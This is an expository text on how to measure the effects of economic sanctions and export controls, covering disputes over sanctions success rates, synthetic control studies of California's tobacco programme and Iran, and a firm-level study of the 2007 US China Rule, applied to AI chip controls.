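| Not political sanctions | 6 | France and Tunisia, over expropriated property |
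| Indeterminate | 3 | The United States and the Netherlands, over Indonesia |
| Success for sanctions | 5 | India and Nepal, 1989 |

That leaves 5 successes in 115 episodes, or about 4 percent. The rate rises to 6 percent if one also excludes the 30 episodes that Pape argued were trade disputes, embargoes, wartime measures or duplicates. He regarded three of the five successes as trivial: Canada kept its embassy to Israel in Tel Aviv, the Soviet Union released six Britons accused of spying, and El Salvador agreed not to free three prisoners.

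Pape's recount lowered the success rate most for sanctions aimed at bringing down a government. The 1990 edition counted 11 successes in 21 such cases, the highest rate for any goal. Pape attributed nine of the 11 to force, classed one as a trade dispute and called one indeterminate, leaving none that he credited to sanctions.

Some of his corrections are hard to dispute. The study had credited sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, but the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and sent warships. In the mixed cases, however, his rules credit force unless documents indicate otherwise. He also re-examined only the successes, so he could find undeserved credit for sanctions but not cases where the study had wrongly denied them credit.

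Jentleson (2000), in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, calls these two errors false positives and false negatives, and considers false negatives the bigger problem. Sometimes the sanctions work but the rest of the strategy fails. The scoring system cannot record this, because a result of 2 with the highest possible contribution gives 8. At other times the sanctions fail but would have worked if the sender had used them better. That claim needs more caution, since it can excuse almost any failure. Hufbauer and colleagues complain about such "if only" arguments, including the claim that sanctions would have worked against apartheid South Africa if only the United States had stopped all trade.

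Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape had mistaken the purpose of the study. He had tested whether sanctions caused a result, she argued, but the study was meant to find out whether and how they contributed to it. Pape defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998).

### The Falklands and Rhodesia

The difference between "contributed" and "caused" matters a great deal in a war. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in April 1982. Britain froze Argentine assets and sent a fleet, and British troops retook the islands in June. The 1990 edition listed this as a success for sanctions, although they cost Argentina only about 0.6 percent of its national product. Hufbauer and colleagues still hold that the asset freeze contributed modestly to the British victory. Pape gives it no credit because Argentina conceded nothing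 until it had lost. He counts economic pressure that weakens an army and speeds its defeat as a success for "economic warfare", which he treats as part of a strategy of force.

Both accounts could be true. The freeze may have made it harder for Argentina to buy arms, and Argentina may still have been ready to put up with it indefinitely. The two sides disagree here about what should count as success for the freeze, and no new document from 1982 would settle that.

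The dispute over Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, is about what ended white rule. A white-minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965, and Britain and the United Nations imposed sanctions. White rule ended in 1979. The 1990 edition counted the episode as a success and put the cost to Rhodesia at 13 percent of national product, the second-highest figure among its 40 successes. Pape credits the guerrilla war. He argues that for ten years the sanctions had little effect on the economy and the government contained the guerrillas easily. Black Rhodesians' incomes fell while white living standards rose. Then, in the mid-1970s, the guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid. The government's position deteriorated quickly, and it sought a settlement.

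The ten years Pape cites are good evidence that sanctions without a serious war would not have ended white rule, at least not within a decade. But the sanctions stayed in force throughout the war, so his before-and-after comparison shows only the added effect of a stronger insurgency. Measuring what the sanctions contributed would require comparison with a Rhodesia that faced the same guerrillas while trading freely, which never existed. A defender of the 1990 verdict could fairly argue that normal trade would have made the war easier for the government to pay for, and Pape himself describes its economic and military position declining together.

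### Which effect each side was estimating

We can list the possibilities using the same terms as for the chip rule and the remote-access rule. The outcome is 1 if the target gives way and 0 if it does not. We assume the target would not have given way if it had faced neither sanctions nor force. In every row below, it gives way when it faces both.

| What would move the target | Sanctions only | Force only | Standalone effect of sanctions | Added effect of sanctions |
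|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force is enough, sanctions are not | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the two together are enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sanctions are enough, force is not | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Pape writes that his aim is to assess the "independent usefulness" of sanctions, or their standalone effect, and he expressly sets aside whether economic pressure makes force more effective. The standalone effect is the right thing to measure for a president who wants to use sanctions instead of going to war. But Pape would then credit force in the third row, even though the sanctions there were indispensable.

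In one place he goes further and claims that force was both necessary and sufficient in all 18 force cases, which is the first row. His evidence seldom supports this. In Rhodesia, it rules out the rows where sanctions alone are enough, but doesn't show whether force would have been enough without them.

Two of Pape's three indeterminate cases are also hard to reconcile with his own question. He judged that either sanctions or force would probably have been enough alone in the American pressure on the Netherlands over Indonesia and in the South African pressure on Lesotho. Both cases fit the second row, where the standalone effect of sanctions is 1. By the test of independent usefulness, both would count as successes, for a total of seven.

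Hufbauer and colleagues tried to assign sanctions a share of the credit, which is similar to measuring their added effect but isn't the same quantity. They remark that in many of the episodes they scored as failures, sanctions were a necessary part of a campaign built mainly around military force. If "necessary" is meant literally, the whole result would have been lost without the sanctions, so their added effect was as large as it could be. Hufbauer and colleagues still gave such cases a 2. Like the averaged shares in the chip example, a score for credit doesn't equal what would change if a government added or dropped the measure.

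### What the later edition recorded about force

In the 2007 edition, Hufbauer and colleagues record whether each episode involved any of three kinds of "companion policy": covert action by intelligence services, quasi-military action such as massing troops on a border, and regular military action. They report the percentage of successes and of failures that involved each kind. Converting these percentages back into counts lets us calculate the success rate with and without a companion policy.

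| Sender's goal | With a companion policy | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 2 of 7 (29%) | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| Regime change or democratisation | 9 of 25 (36%) | 16 of 55 (29%) |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 0 of 5 (0%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Weakening military potential | 7 of 14 (50%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Other major change | 4 of 17 (24%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| All | 22 of 68 (32%) | 48 of 136 (35%) |

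"Success" in this table already includes a judgement about how much the sanctions contributed, so the figures don't establish that force makes little difference to whether sanctions work. In Panama in 1989 and Haiti in 1994, the sender achieved its goal, but the authors scored both episodes as failures for sanctions because military measures had far outweighed them. The more decisive the force, the less likely an episode is to count as a success, whatever the sanctions did. The authors call the figures somewhat misleading for this reason.

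Other researchers had objected that a statistical analysis should estimate the contribution of sanctions, so the data shouldn't include a scorer's opinion of it. In response, the 2007 edition reports separate regressions for the result, the contribution and the combined success score, using 184 observations. Companion policies have no statistically significant association with any of the three.

The regressions also cast doubt on the authors' best-known advice, to use sanctions for modest goals. Pursuing a modest goal multiplies the odds of "success" by about four, but it multiplies the odds that the sender got what it wanted by only about 1.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The advantage of modest goals therefore comes almost entirely from the contribution marks. Sanctions may contribute more when little is at stake, or scorers may give them more credit when there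 is no military force to credit as well. The regressions can't separate these explanations.

A reanalysis of the 1990 data had already weakened several other recommendations. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, used a model for ranked outcomes and found that most of the relationships behind the advice were not statistically significant. Some held only under certain conditions. International cooperation was associated with less success only when no international organisation took part, and outside countries undermined sanctions only when the target had depended on the sender for imports.

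Researchers also disagree about whether sanctions work better when they do more economic damage. This link is among the more robust findings of the 2007 regressions, but Pape found no significant relationship in his recoded data. His regression had little chance of detecting one, though, because so few of the 85 cases were successes. Bapat and colleagues note that many scholars have come to believe sanctions can work under identifiable conditions but differ over which condition is key. The 2007 statistics also cover only episodes that began by 2000, and senders have since made more use of asset freezes and travel bans aimed at individuals.

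### Hard cases and successful threats

Governments probably use force in the cases they expect to be hard, which would explain why the 2007 regressions seem to show that armies and intelligence services don't help them get their way. Governments used companion policies in 16 percent of the episodes with modest goals and in about half of those that aimed to weaken a military power or bring about another major change. Comparing only episodes with the same goal removes some of this difference, but those episodes also vary in difficulty, and a government that has watched sanctions fail for two years knows things about its target that no dataset records.

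Pape's figures on duration fit this account. The eight episodes he coded as successful or indeterminate lasted an average of 14 months from the start of sanctions to the target's concession, compared with 30 months for the 18 that force decided. He uses this gap to reply to those who think sanctions needed more time, and suggests that senders often turn to force because sanctions have visibly failed. If so, force was used in the episodes where sanctions had already done badly, while many of the episodes without force involved targets that were never very determined. Comparing the two groups therefore makes sanctions alone look more effective than they would have been against more determined targets.

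Threats create a bias in the opposite direction. If a target concedes as soon as a sender threatens sanctions, the sender never imposes them, and the episode may go unrecorded. Suppose senders threaten sanctions in 100 disputes, 40 targets concede at once, and 12 of the other 60 concede after sanctions begin. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 12 in 60, or 20 percent. But the policy of threatening sanctions and imposing them when necessary succeeded in 52 of the 100 disputes.

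Jentleson notes that such cases are harder to find and warns that leaving them out can bias conclusions about effectiveness. Hufbauer and colleagues date an episode from the first official threat, so they include the threats they know of. However, they dropped 11 threat cases from the regressions because the target had borne no cost from actual sanctions. Some targets also change course before anyone threatens them, and these cases are very hard to detect.

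In four of the five cases Pape counts as successes, the target's economic loss was zero or negligible. South Korea, for example, cancelled its purchase of a nuclear reprocessing plant under American and Canadian pressure, with no measured economic loss. One would expect such small losses if sanctions work mainly as threats. They also fit Pape's view that sanctions work mainly on small matters, and that in two of the trivial cases the target may never have wanted to do anything else.

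### Whether sanctions work and whether to use them

Baldwin argues in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* that policymakers most need to know whether to use sanctions, which is a separate question from whether sanctions achieve their goal. Whether to use them depends on what they cost and on what the alternatives would cost and achieve. Neither Pape nor the 1990 study makes that comparison.

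An invented example shows that the disputed success rate can affect the decision, depending on how much sanctions cost. Suppose the goal is worth 100 to the sender, sanctions cost 2, and war costs 90 and would succeed 80 percent of the time. With Pape's success rate of about 5 percent, sanctions have an expected value of 5 − 2 = 3, compared with 80 − 90 = −10 for war and 0 for doing nothing. Sanctions are the best choice even though they nearly always fail. A success rate of 34 percent raises their value to 32 but doesn't change the decision. If sanctions cost 10 instead, their value is −5 at Pape's rate and 24 at the higher rate, so the sender would need to know which rate is right to choose between sanctions and doing nothing.

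Baldwin accepts that his argument still requires an estimate of how often sanctions succeed. Pape objects to Baldwin's earlier book, from 1985, which counted harming the target as at least a partial success. He argues that if imposing sanctions is itself a success, no evidence could ever show that they failed. Jentleson makes the related point that sanctions look good compared with war, but the real alternatives are often less extreme. He adds that a measure can be better than the other options and still not do what its supporters promise.

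### What carries over to chip controls

Pape would have left chip controls out of his count, because he defines a sanction as economic pressure meant to make a government change its political behaviour. A "strategic embargo" withholds particular goods to prevent or delay an improvement in an adversary's military capability, and the target cannot end it by making concessions. American controls on advanced chips closely fit that description. Hufbauer and colleagues do include such measures, such as the West's Cold War controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, under the goal of weakening military potential. Their success rate for that goal is 9 in 29, but the group also contains both world wars, so the rate would be a poor guide to a chip rule's chances of success.

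Some of the difficulties disappear when the aim is to deny capability. The outcome is then a quantity, such as the number of chips a country obtains or the computing power its developers can use, and studies of firms under export controls measure similar outcomes. An evaluator can ask how many units each measure removed without having to score a partial concession as a 2 or a 3. But the evaluator lacks Pape's most useful evidence, which was the date of a concession and sometimes the leader's explanation for it, because a shortage of computing power builds up over years without any official in Beijing deciding on it.

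The problem of hard cases also applies to chip export controls. Officials add rules where earlier ones have failed to stop smuggling, so the countries with the most rules may well be those where the most chips are smuggled. A simple comparison of countries would then make it look as if additional rules cause smuggling.

A credible threat of sanctions may win the concession before any sanctions are imposed, whereas threatening a chip control mostly gives buyers a reason to stockpile. For export controls, leaving out measures that a government threatened but never imposed would therefore hide a drawback more often than a success.

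One measure can also serve both purposes. If Washington offered to relax its chip controls in return for a political concession, and Beijing agreed, the controls would have become a sanction in Pape's sense. An evaluator would then have to determine whether Beijing conceded to get the chips or because of tariffs or military pressure applied in the same months.

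## Synthetic control when several measures start together

When a package of measures applies in only one country or state, an evaluator can't average over a large group of affected cases, and often no single unaffected case resembles the affected one. Synthetic control uses a weighted average of several unaffected countries or states to estimate what would have happened in the affected one without the package. The procedure has five steps.

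1. Collect past outcomes for the affected unit and for a "donor pool" of similar units that the measure did not reach.
2. Find a weight for each donor so that the weighted average follows the affected unit's past as closely as possible. No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to one.
3. Keep the weights fixed and continue the average into the period after the measure began.
4. Subtract the average from the real outcome. The gap is the estimated effect.
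5. Repeat the exercise for each donor, pretending that the measure had reached it, to see how often a gap of that size appears by chance.

In symbols, let unit 1 be the affected one, let j run over the donors, and let T be the last period before the measure. The weights w_j minimise

Σ (Y_1t − Σ w_j Y_jt)², summed over all periods t up to T,

and the estimated effect in any later period is

gap_t = Y_1t − Σ w_j Y_jt.

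The figures in this invented example are in units of computing power. A package of rules takes effect in country A at the start of year 4, but not in countries B, C or D.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country B | 40 | 44 | 50 | 54 | 60 |
| Country C | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Country D | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Synthetic A | 48 | 55 | 61 | 68 | 75 |
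| Country A | 48 | 55 | 61 | 58 | 57 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −18 |

Weights of 0.5 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.2 for D reproduce A's first three years exactly. In year 5 they give 30 + 36 + 9 = 75, while A has 57, so the estimated effect is −18. A's figure fell by only 4 between year 3 and year 5.

The chance test doesn't work well here. C has the most computing power in every year and D has the least, so no average of the other countries can match either of them. Even if all the matches were good, with four countries, one picked at random would have the largest gap a quarter of the time.

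The average of donors should match the affected unit over a long period before the measures start, because many unobserved factors affect the outcome and units differ in how strongly they respond to each. If the average follows the affected unit through years of changing conditions, it probably responds to those factors in a similar way. Difference-in-differences makes the stronger assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the measures.

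### California's tobacco programme

The best-known application is to Proposition 99, a tobacco control programme that California's voters passed in November 1988. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) compares cigarette sales in California with a weighted average of sales in 38 other states, with weights chosen to match California's past sales, cigarette prices, income, share of young people and beer consumption. Five states received all the weight: Utah (0.334), Nevada (0.234), Montana (0.199), Colorado (0.164) and Connecticut (0.069). Sales in this "synthetic California" were 92 packs per person in 1988, close to the real figure of 90, whereas the average for all 38 states was 114.

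From 1989 to 2000, annual cigarette sales in California averaged almost 20 packs per person less than in synthetic California, a reduction of about 25 percent. By 2000 the gap was about 26 packs. The mean squared gap was about 130 times as large after the programme began as before, a higher ratio than in any of the 38 donor states. If the programme had no effect, the probability that California would have the highest ratio of the 39 states would be 1 in 39, or 2.6 percent.

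Proposition 99 raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack, spent the revenue on health and anti-smoking education, and paid for media campaigns. It also led to many local rules on smoking. No Californian town had required restaurants to be entirely smoke-free before 1989, and about 140 such laws passed between then and 2000. The state banned smoking in enclosed workplaces in 1994. The gap of 26 packs is the combined effect of all these measures and the tobacco industry's response, which included more advertising and lobbying in California. Data on these 39 states can't show whether the tax alone would have cut sales by 20 packs or by 2.

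The choice of donors also affects which package the gap measures. Abadie and colleagues dropped four states that started their own programmes and seven that raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more. That limit is twice California's increase, so a state could have copied California's tax and stayed in the pool. If Utah or Nevada raised its tax during the 1990s, the gap leaves out some of the tax's effect and comes closer to measuring only the added effect of the campaigns and smoking rules. Stone and colleagues warn that selecting comparison states by what they did later can introduce bias, but the results held when Abadie and colleagues put the discarded states back.

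Cuts to the programme in the early 1990s offer a hint about how much each part contributed. In 1991 California diverted much of the tax revenue to unrelated medical services, and in 1992 the governor halted the media campaign, which returned later that year with less money. Abadie and colleagues cite a regression study by Fichtenberg and Glantz, who estimated that the programme sped up the yearly decline in sales by 2.72 packs per person until 1992 and by only 0.67 packs afterwards. The drop could mean that the media campaign caused much of the earlier effect, or that the tax had most of its effect in the first few years. Other states in the comparison were also adopting tobacco programmes by then, which may have made California's effect look smaller.

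### Iran after 2012

Iran is the standard case for sanctions. A US law passed in December 2011 targeted foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. In January 2012 the European Union adopted an embargo on Iranian oil. In March the payments network SWIFT disconnected designated Iranian banks, and in July the embargo took effect.

Gharehgozli (2017) weighted 13 countries to match Iran before 2011 and found that sanctions had cut Iran's output by as much as 17 percent by 2014. Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, point out that this estimate attributes the whole shortfall to sanctions. They also doubt that the method suits Iran, because sanctions began with the revolution and have varied in strength ever since, leaving no clear period without them.

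*Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (Spruk, 2026) deals more directly with the problem of other changes. It matched Iran's income per person from 1996 to 2011 with that of 19 developing countries on normal terms with the West. Synthetic Iran is mostly Mexico (0.37), Nigeria (0.25), Thailand (0.24) and Kazakhstan (0.13). The standard method gives a loss of about 12 percent in 2012–15 and about 8 percent from then until 2024, but much else happened to Iran in those years.

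| What else changed | How Spruk dealt with it |
|---|---|
| UN sanctions from 2006, a political crisis in 2009 and a subsidy reform in 2010 | Treated them as part of the period before, and tested false and earlier start dates |
| World oil prices fell by more than half from 2014 | Adjusted for each country's dependence on oil |
| The nuclear deal brought relief in 2016–17 | Estimated those years separately |
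| The United States left the deal in 2018 and later ended its waivers for buyers of Iranian oil | Estimated 2018–24 separately |
| Iran's oil exports recovered, mostly through sales to China | Named it as a possible source of error |

Oil mattered most. Before 2012, Iran's oil rents, the revenue from oil above the cost of producing it, averaged 22.9 percent of national output, compared with only 7.3 percent for synthetic Iran. Synthetic Iran matched Iran's past despite this difference because oil prices and incomes in developing countries had risen together for years. An oil exporter and a manufacturing country can look alike throughout a boom and then diverge when the price of oil falls. Spruk calls an influence hidden in this way a "silent factor".

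To correct for it, Spruk used the comparison countries to estimate how much dependence on oil hurt growth, adding Azerbaijan and Angola because both depended on oil even more than Iran did. Each percentage point of oil rents lowered income in 2018–24 by about 0.013 log points, or roughly 1.3 percent. Multiplied by the difference of 15.5 points, that comes to about 0.198. Adding this to the standard estimate for those years gives −0.089 + 0.198 = +0.109, which at face value means that sanctions made Iran richer. Spruk doesn't believe that number either and concludes that these data can't establish the long-run effect. The correction barely changes the estimated loss in 2012–15.

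The study also gives an upper limit on the bias of a synthetic control, κ × η, where η is the systematic part of the mismatch before the measure and κ, the "leverage", measures how far later conditions lie outside the range of earlier ones. Synthetic Iran differed from the real one by 0.0144 log points on average before 2012. In 2012–15 the leverage was 7.9, so if the whole mismatch was systematic, the bias could be 0.11, nearly as large as the estimated loss of 0.127. In 2018–24 the leverage was 26.7, and on the same assumption the bias could be 0.38, four times the estimated loss for those years. The finding for the early years is therefore moderately secure, but a close fit before a measure is weak evidence about what would have happened without it a decade later.

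The 12 percent is the added effect of several measures together, in the sense used for the chip rule and the remote-access rule. Iran was already under UN sanctions when the embargo and the banking restrictions began, and its earlier record reflects those sanctions. The estimate therefore doesn't measure the total effect of sanctions on Iran. It also doesn't separate the effect of the embargo from that of the banking restrictions, because the two began within months of each other and the data are yearly.

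### Donors that adopted part of the package

Adding more unaffected donors would not separate the parts. For that, an evaluator needs donors that adopted some of the components.

Suppose B, C and D in the invented example had all adopted a chip rule at the start of year 4, while A adopted the same chip rule and a remote-access rule. The weights and the gap of −18 would stay the same, but synthetic A would now represent A with only the chip rule, and −18 would be the added effect of the remote-access rule. To estimate each component's added effect in a package of five, an evaluator needs five such donor groups, each lacking a different component.

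Staggered starts within the affected unit can also help separate the measures' effects. Suppose instead that the donors had no rules, and that A's chip rule began in year 4 and its remote-access rule in year 5. The gap of −10 in year 4 is the effect of the chip rule alone. The further −8 in year 5 is the effect of the remote-access rule only if the chip rule's effect would have stayed at −10. If it would have grown to −15 anyway, the remote-access rule added −3. Long intervals between starting dates make it easier to see how the earlier effect was changing, but donors that adopted only the chip rule would be a better guide.

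Agarwal, Shah and Shen (2020), in *Synthetic Interventions*, generalized the use of partly treated donors. They learn the weights from a period when every unit was in the same condition, usually with no measure in force, and apply them to donors that later adopted a particular treatment, which could be one component or a combination. This estimates the affected unit's outcome under that treatment, and repeating it for each donor group allows comparisons between treatments.

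Agarwal and colleagues tested this on an online retailer's experiment with 25 groups of customers and four price levels (full price and discounts of 10, 30 and 50 percent). The retailer had tried every price on every group, so the right answers were known. The researchers used 50 of the 100 results to predict the other 50. At each discount level, the median prediction had at least 98 percent less squared error than using the average of the groups with that discount. This test was much easier than evaluating laws, because the retailer had assigned customers to prices at random and measured them for only eight days.

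The journal version of *Synthetic Interventions*, from December 2025, returns to the tobacco data. mlsynth's *Synthetic Interventions (SI)*, a guide to a software version of the method, explains how to use states that the original study had discarded. Alaska, Hawaii, Maryland, Michigan, New Jersey, New York and Washington raised cigarette taxes, so a weighted combination of them can estimate sales in a California that had only raised its tax. Subtracting that estimate from real sales would give the added effect of the rest of Proposition 99 if the tax increases were comparable. They were not quite comparable, because these states raised taxes by at least 50 cents, against California's 25, and at various dates, which the method handles only approximately by looking at 1999–2002.

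The weights can be carried over only if they still describe the affected unit once the treatment begins. California must respond to a tax as the weighted combination of tax-raising states does, and its past sales without the tax can't confirm that. In a simulation by mlsynth, the average mismatch before treatment was almost the same whether this assumption held (0.53) or failed (0.55), but the average error after treatment was 0.24 when it held and 7.46 when it failed.

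A partial check is to predict the donors' known outcomes. For the tobacco study, mlsynth reports that the predictions held up in 26 of 38 states with neither policy, 6 of 7 that raised taxes and 3 of 5 with programmes. These results are reassuring for the tax comparison, although it has only seven states, and much less reassuring for the programmes.

With many measures, even finding a separate donor group for each combination becomes unrealistic. *Synthetic Combinations* (Agarwal et al., 2023) estimates the outcome of every combination for every unit from a much smaller set of observations. For N units and p measures there are N × 2^p outcomes, or 1,600 for 50 countries and five measures. The number of observations needed grows with N + s²p, multiplied by a factor that depends on how varied the units are, where s is the number of terms needed to describe the effects of the measures. If the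 five measures never interact, s is 6, with one term for the baseline and one for each measure, and N + s²p is 230.

The saving depends on s being small, which means that most interactions are zero. That assumption may be reasonable for film ratings, one of the cases on which *Synthetic Combinations* was tested. But governments often choose the parts of a package because they expect them to reinforce each other, so assuming that most interactions are zero may remove much of what the evaluator wanted to measure.

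| Approach | Data required | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected donors | A long common past, and donors that never adopt any component | The package effect |
| Donors with all but one component | The same, except that donors adopt the rest of the package at about the same time as the affected unit | The added effect of the missing component |
| Staggered starts in one unit | Unaffected donors and long intervals between starting dates | The first component's standalone effect, then the added effects of later ones |
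| Synthetic interventions | A long period with all units in the same condition, then a group of donors under each treatment | The outcome under each treatment |
| Synthetic combinations | Many units under varied combinations, with few interactions | The outcome under every combination |

### Building a synthetic China

These methods are hard to apply to Chinese AI after October 2022 because suitable donor countries are hard to find. The United States is the only other country with an AI industry of similar size, but it can't represent a world without the controls. It imposed them, it began subsidising chip factories two months earlier, and its companies could buy chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sold to China. Without the United States, every donor is below China's level, so no weighted average of them can reach it. The tobacco study had the same problem with New Hampshire, which had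 the highest cigarette sales of all the donors. Its mean squared mismatch was 3,437, compared with a median of about 6.

An evaluator could compare growth rates instead of levels. That fixes the arithmetic, but the donor countries still have much smaller AI industries than China, and few of them train the largest models. They also lack China's capacity to build up domestic chipmakers in response to a chip ban, so even donors under a similar ban might react quite differently.

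The controls have also affected the possible donors. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips in Malaysian data centres. Suppose Malaysia has a weight of 0.3 in synthetic China, and demand from Chinese companies added 10 units to Malaysia's computing power. Synthetic China would then be 3 units too high, and the controls would seem to have removed 3 units more than they did. *Network Synthetic Interventions* (2022) extends the method to units that affect one another by accounting for the treatment of each unit's neighbours as well as its own. To use it here, an evaluator would need donors whose neighbours had faced similar controls, but the donors have no trading partner comparable to China other than China itself.

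The timing is also a problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the October controls, and demand for AI chips rose around the world. This boom poses the same difficulty as the oil price in Spruk's study, because data from before 2022 are little help in predicting which countries would gain most from it. If China was better placed to benefit than its synthetic version, the gap between them would understate the harm from the controls, and if it was worse placed, the gap would overstate it. Spruk's correction needs a measure of exposure taken beforehand, and donors both more and less exposed than the affected country. Azerbaijan and Angola served that purpose for Iran, but the only plausible donor more exposed than China is the United States.

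Recent work on improving the weights doesn't remove these obstacles. *Targeted Synthetic Control Method* (Wang, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses machine learning to adjust the weights where the match with the past is imperfect, while keeping the result a true average of the donors. The method still assumes that no unit affects another and that nobody reacts before the measure starts. Chinese buyers who stockpiled chips ahead of a new rule would violate the second assumption. Abadie and colleagues suggest moving the start back to the first date when anyone could have reacted, which helps if the evaluator knows that date.

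Even a perfect synthetic China would show only the combined effects of the controls, because BIS introduced them in batches. The gap between the October 2022 and December 2024 batches might allow a rough estimate of what the later batch added, but BIS revised the chip and equipment rules in between.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a synthetic-control estimate of these controls. AI Frontiers built its counterfactual from a scenario about SMIC instead. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, applied a related method to the sudden success of deep learning in 2012, using computer science conferences outside AI, rather than countries, as the donors. They estimated that the technology firms among the world's 500 largest companies published 44 more papers a year at each major AI conference than they would have otherwise, while universities ranked 201st to 300th published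 14 fewer.

That study avoids the problem of scale because there are dozens of comparable conferences, but its result is also a package effect. Deep learning increased the value of computing power, large datasets and trained researchers at the same time, and big firms had more of each. Ahmed and Wahed needed a separate analysis of the papers' topics to argue that computing power was part of the cause. Smaller units could also help with export controls, since one country contains many firms and products and a rule seldom reaches all of them. A study of the 2007 China Rule, an earlier American export control, uses a related estimator as a check.

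## Comparing firms and products that only some measures reached

No group of countries is a good comparison for China, but China contains thousands of firms, and customs offices sort their imports into thousands of product codes. Export controls never reach all of them. BIS restricts some kinds of machines but not others, and puts some electronics companies on the Entity List but not their competitors. An evaluator can therefore use difference-in-differences within China to compare the firms or products that a measure reached with those it didn't. A recession or a new subsidy doesn't bias the comparison if it affects both groups equally.

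Uneven coverage can also separate the effects of measures that start on the same day. In the invented example, a government might apply the remote-access rule to every firm but the chip rule to only some.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms under both rules | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Firms under the remote-access rule only | 100 | 95 | −5 |

The added effect of the chip rule is −60 − (−5) = −55. If a and b are the standalone effects of the chip rule and the remote-access rule, and i is their interaction, the calculation is (a + b + i) − b = a + i. The subtraction removes the remote-access rule's standalone effect but leaves the interaction, because only firms under both rules experience it.

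This comparison works only if the remote-access rule by itself would affect both groups equally. If the firms under the chip rule relied more on rented computing power, and the remote-access rule alone would have lowered their outcome by 15 units instead of 5, the estimate would be −65 even though the chip rule's true added effect was still −55. The chip rule must also be the only measure that applies to one group and not the other. Otherwise, the −55 would combine its effect with those of other measures.

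### Products that BIS dropped from a draft

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found a promising comparison group in the history of the 2007 China Rule. The rule required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would use them for military purposes. BIS's July 2006 draft covered 77 product codes. After a public consultation, BIS dropped 18 of them, and the final rule of June 2007 covered the other 59.

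Liu and colleagues followed about 10,400 Chinese firms between 2000 and 2013. Firms in the restricted group had imported any of the 59 restricted products before 2007, while those in the comparison group had imported at least one of the 18 dropped products and none of the 59. The study compared firms in the same county and year, allowing for differences in earlier sales growth, research and patenting. It also compared Chinese suppliers of the restricted products with those of the dropped ones.

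| Outcome | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Restricted goods imported from the United States, by value | −89.5% |
| Restricted goods imported from all countries, by value | −55.4% |
| Research and development (R&D) spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the restricted goods | +65.1% |
| Related patent applications by domestic suppliers | +361% |

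The import figures probably exaggerate the rule's effect because of how the groups are defined. A factory that bought one grinding machine in 2004 might not have needed another after 2007 even without the rule. Firms in the comparison group had bought no restricted goods before 2007, so their purchases could only rise. Liu and colleagues also ran a regression that compares restricted and dropped products directly, which avoids this problem. All its estimates are negative, but with only 77 products, none is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

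R&D and patents don't have that problem, since firms didn't enter either group because of their research. But the 49.1 percent rise in R&D depends on the unit of money used. Many firms reported no R&D, so Liu and colleagues used a transformation that resembles a logarithm but also works for zero. It gives more weight to a firm that starts doing research when the unit is smaller. Restricted firms became 3.6 percentage points more likely to report any R&D, so measuring the same spending in units a thousand times smaller would add 0.036 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.25 to the coefficient of 0.395, and the 49 percent would become about 90 percent. The rise is real in either unit, but neither percentage measures how much more a typical firm spent.

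Liu and colleagues then matched each restricted firm with a very similar comparison firm. The effect on R&D shrank to about 10 percent and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect on patents remained large and significant. But 83 percent of the matched firms already did R&D before the rule, compared with 32 percent of the full sample, so few were left that could start.

Whether the 18 dropped products are a fair comparison depends on why BIS dropped them. It considered, in order of importance, how useful each product was to the Chinese military, how much of it American firms exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. Military usefulness is the most worrying criterion, because if Beijing was promoting domestic production of the same goods for its own military reasons, research on them would have grown faster even without the American rule. BIS also had reason to keep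 products that China could not easily replace. Restricting those products may have had a larger effect than restricting the 18 would have had, so the estimate may not apply to other products.

The two groups contain very different products. Half of the dropped codes are instruments for testing and measuring, while the restricted codes are mostly machine tools, aircraft engines, computers and telecommunications equipment. If Chinese telecommunications firms would have patented more after 2007 anyway, the comparison counts that growth as an effect of the rule. It is reassuring that R&D and patenting moved in parallel in the two groups before 2007, and that controlling for each industry's trade and tariffs barely changes the results. But neither check rules out a boom in one industry that began at about the same time as the rule.

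Anticipation probably biases the estimate in the other direction. Importers of the dropped products spent almost a year expecting to need licences, and some may have started looking for domestic alternatives. Any research they began as a precaution makes the estimated effect of the rule too small.

The 361 percent figure for suppliers needs the most caution. It represents an increase of about 0.07 related patents per supplier per year from a base of about 0.02, or one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers. Liu and colleagues had no records of who supplied whom before 2014, so some firms may count as suppliers because they had innovated successfully after the rule. The outcome measure is also biased towards the restricted group, because "related" patents are those on restricted products, and a lathe maker will naturally file more of them than a voltmeter maker whenever Chinese patenting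 grows. Total patenting by the suppliers did not rise significantly. A fairer test would compare lathe patents by lathe makers with voltmeter patents by voltmeter makers.

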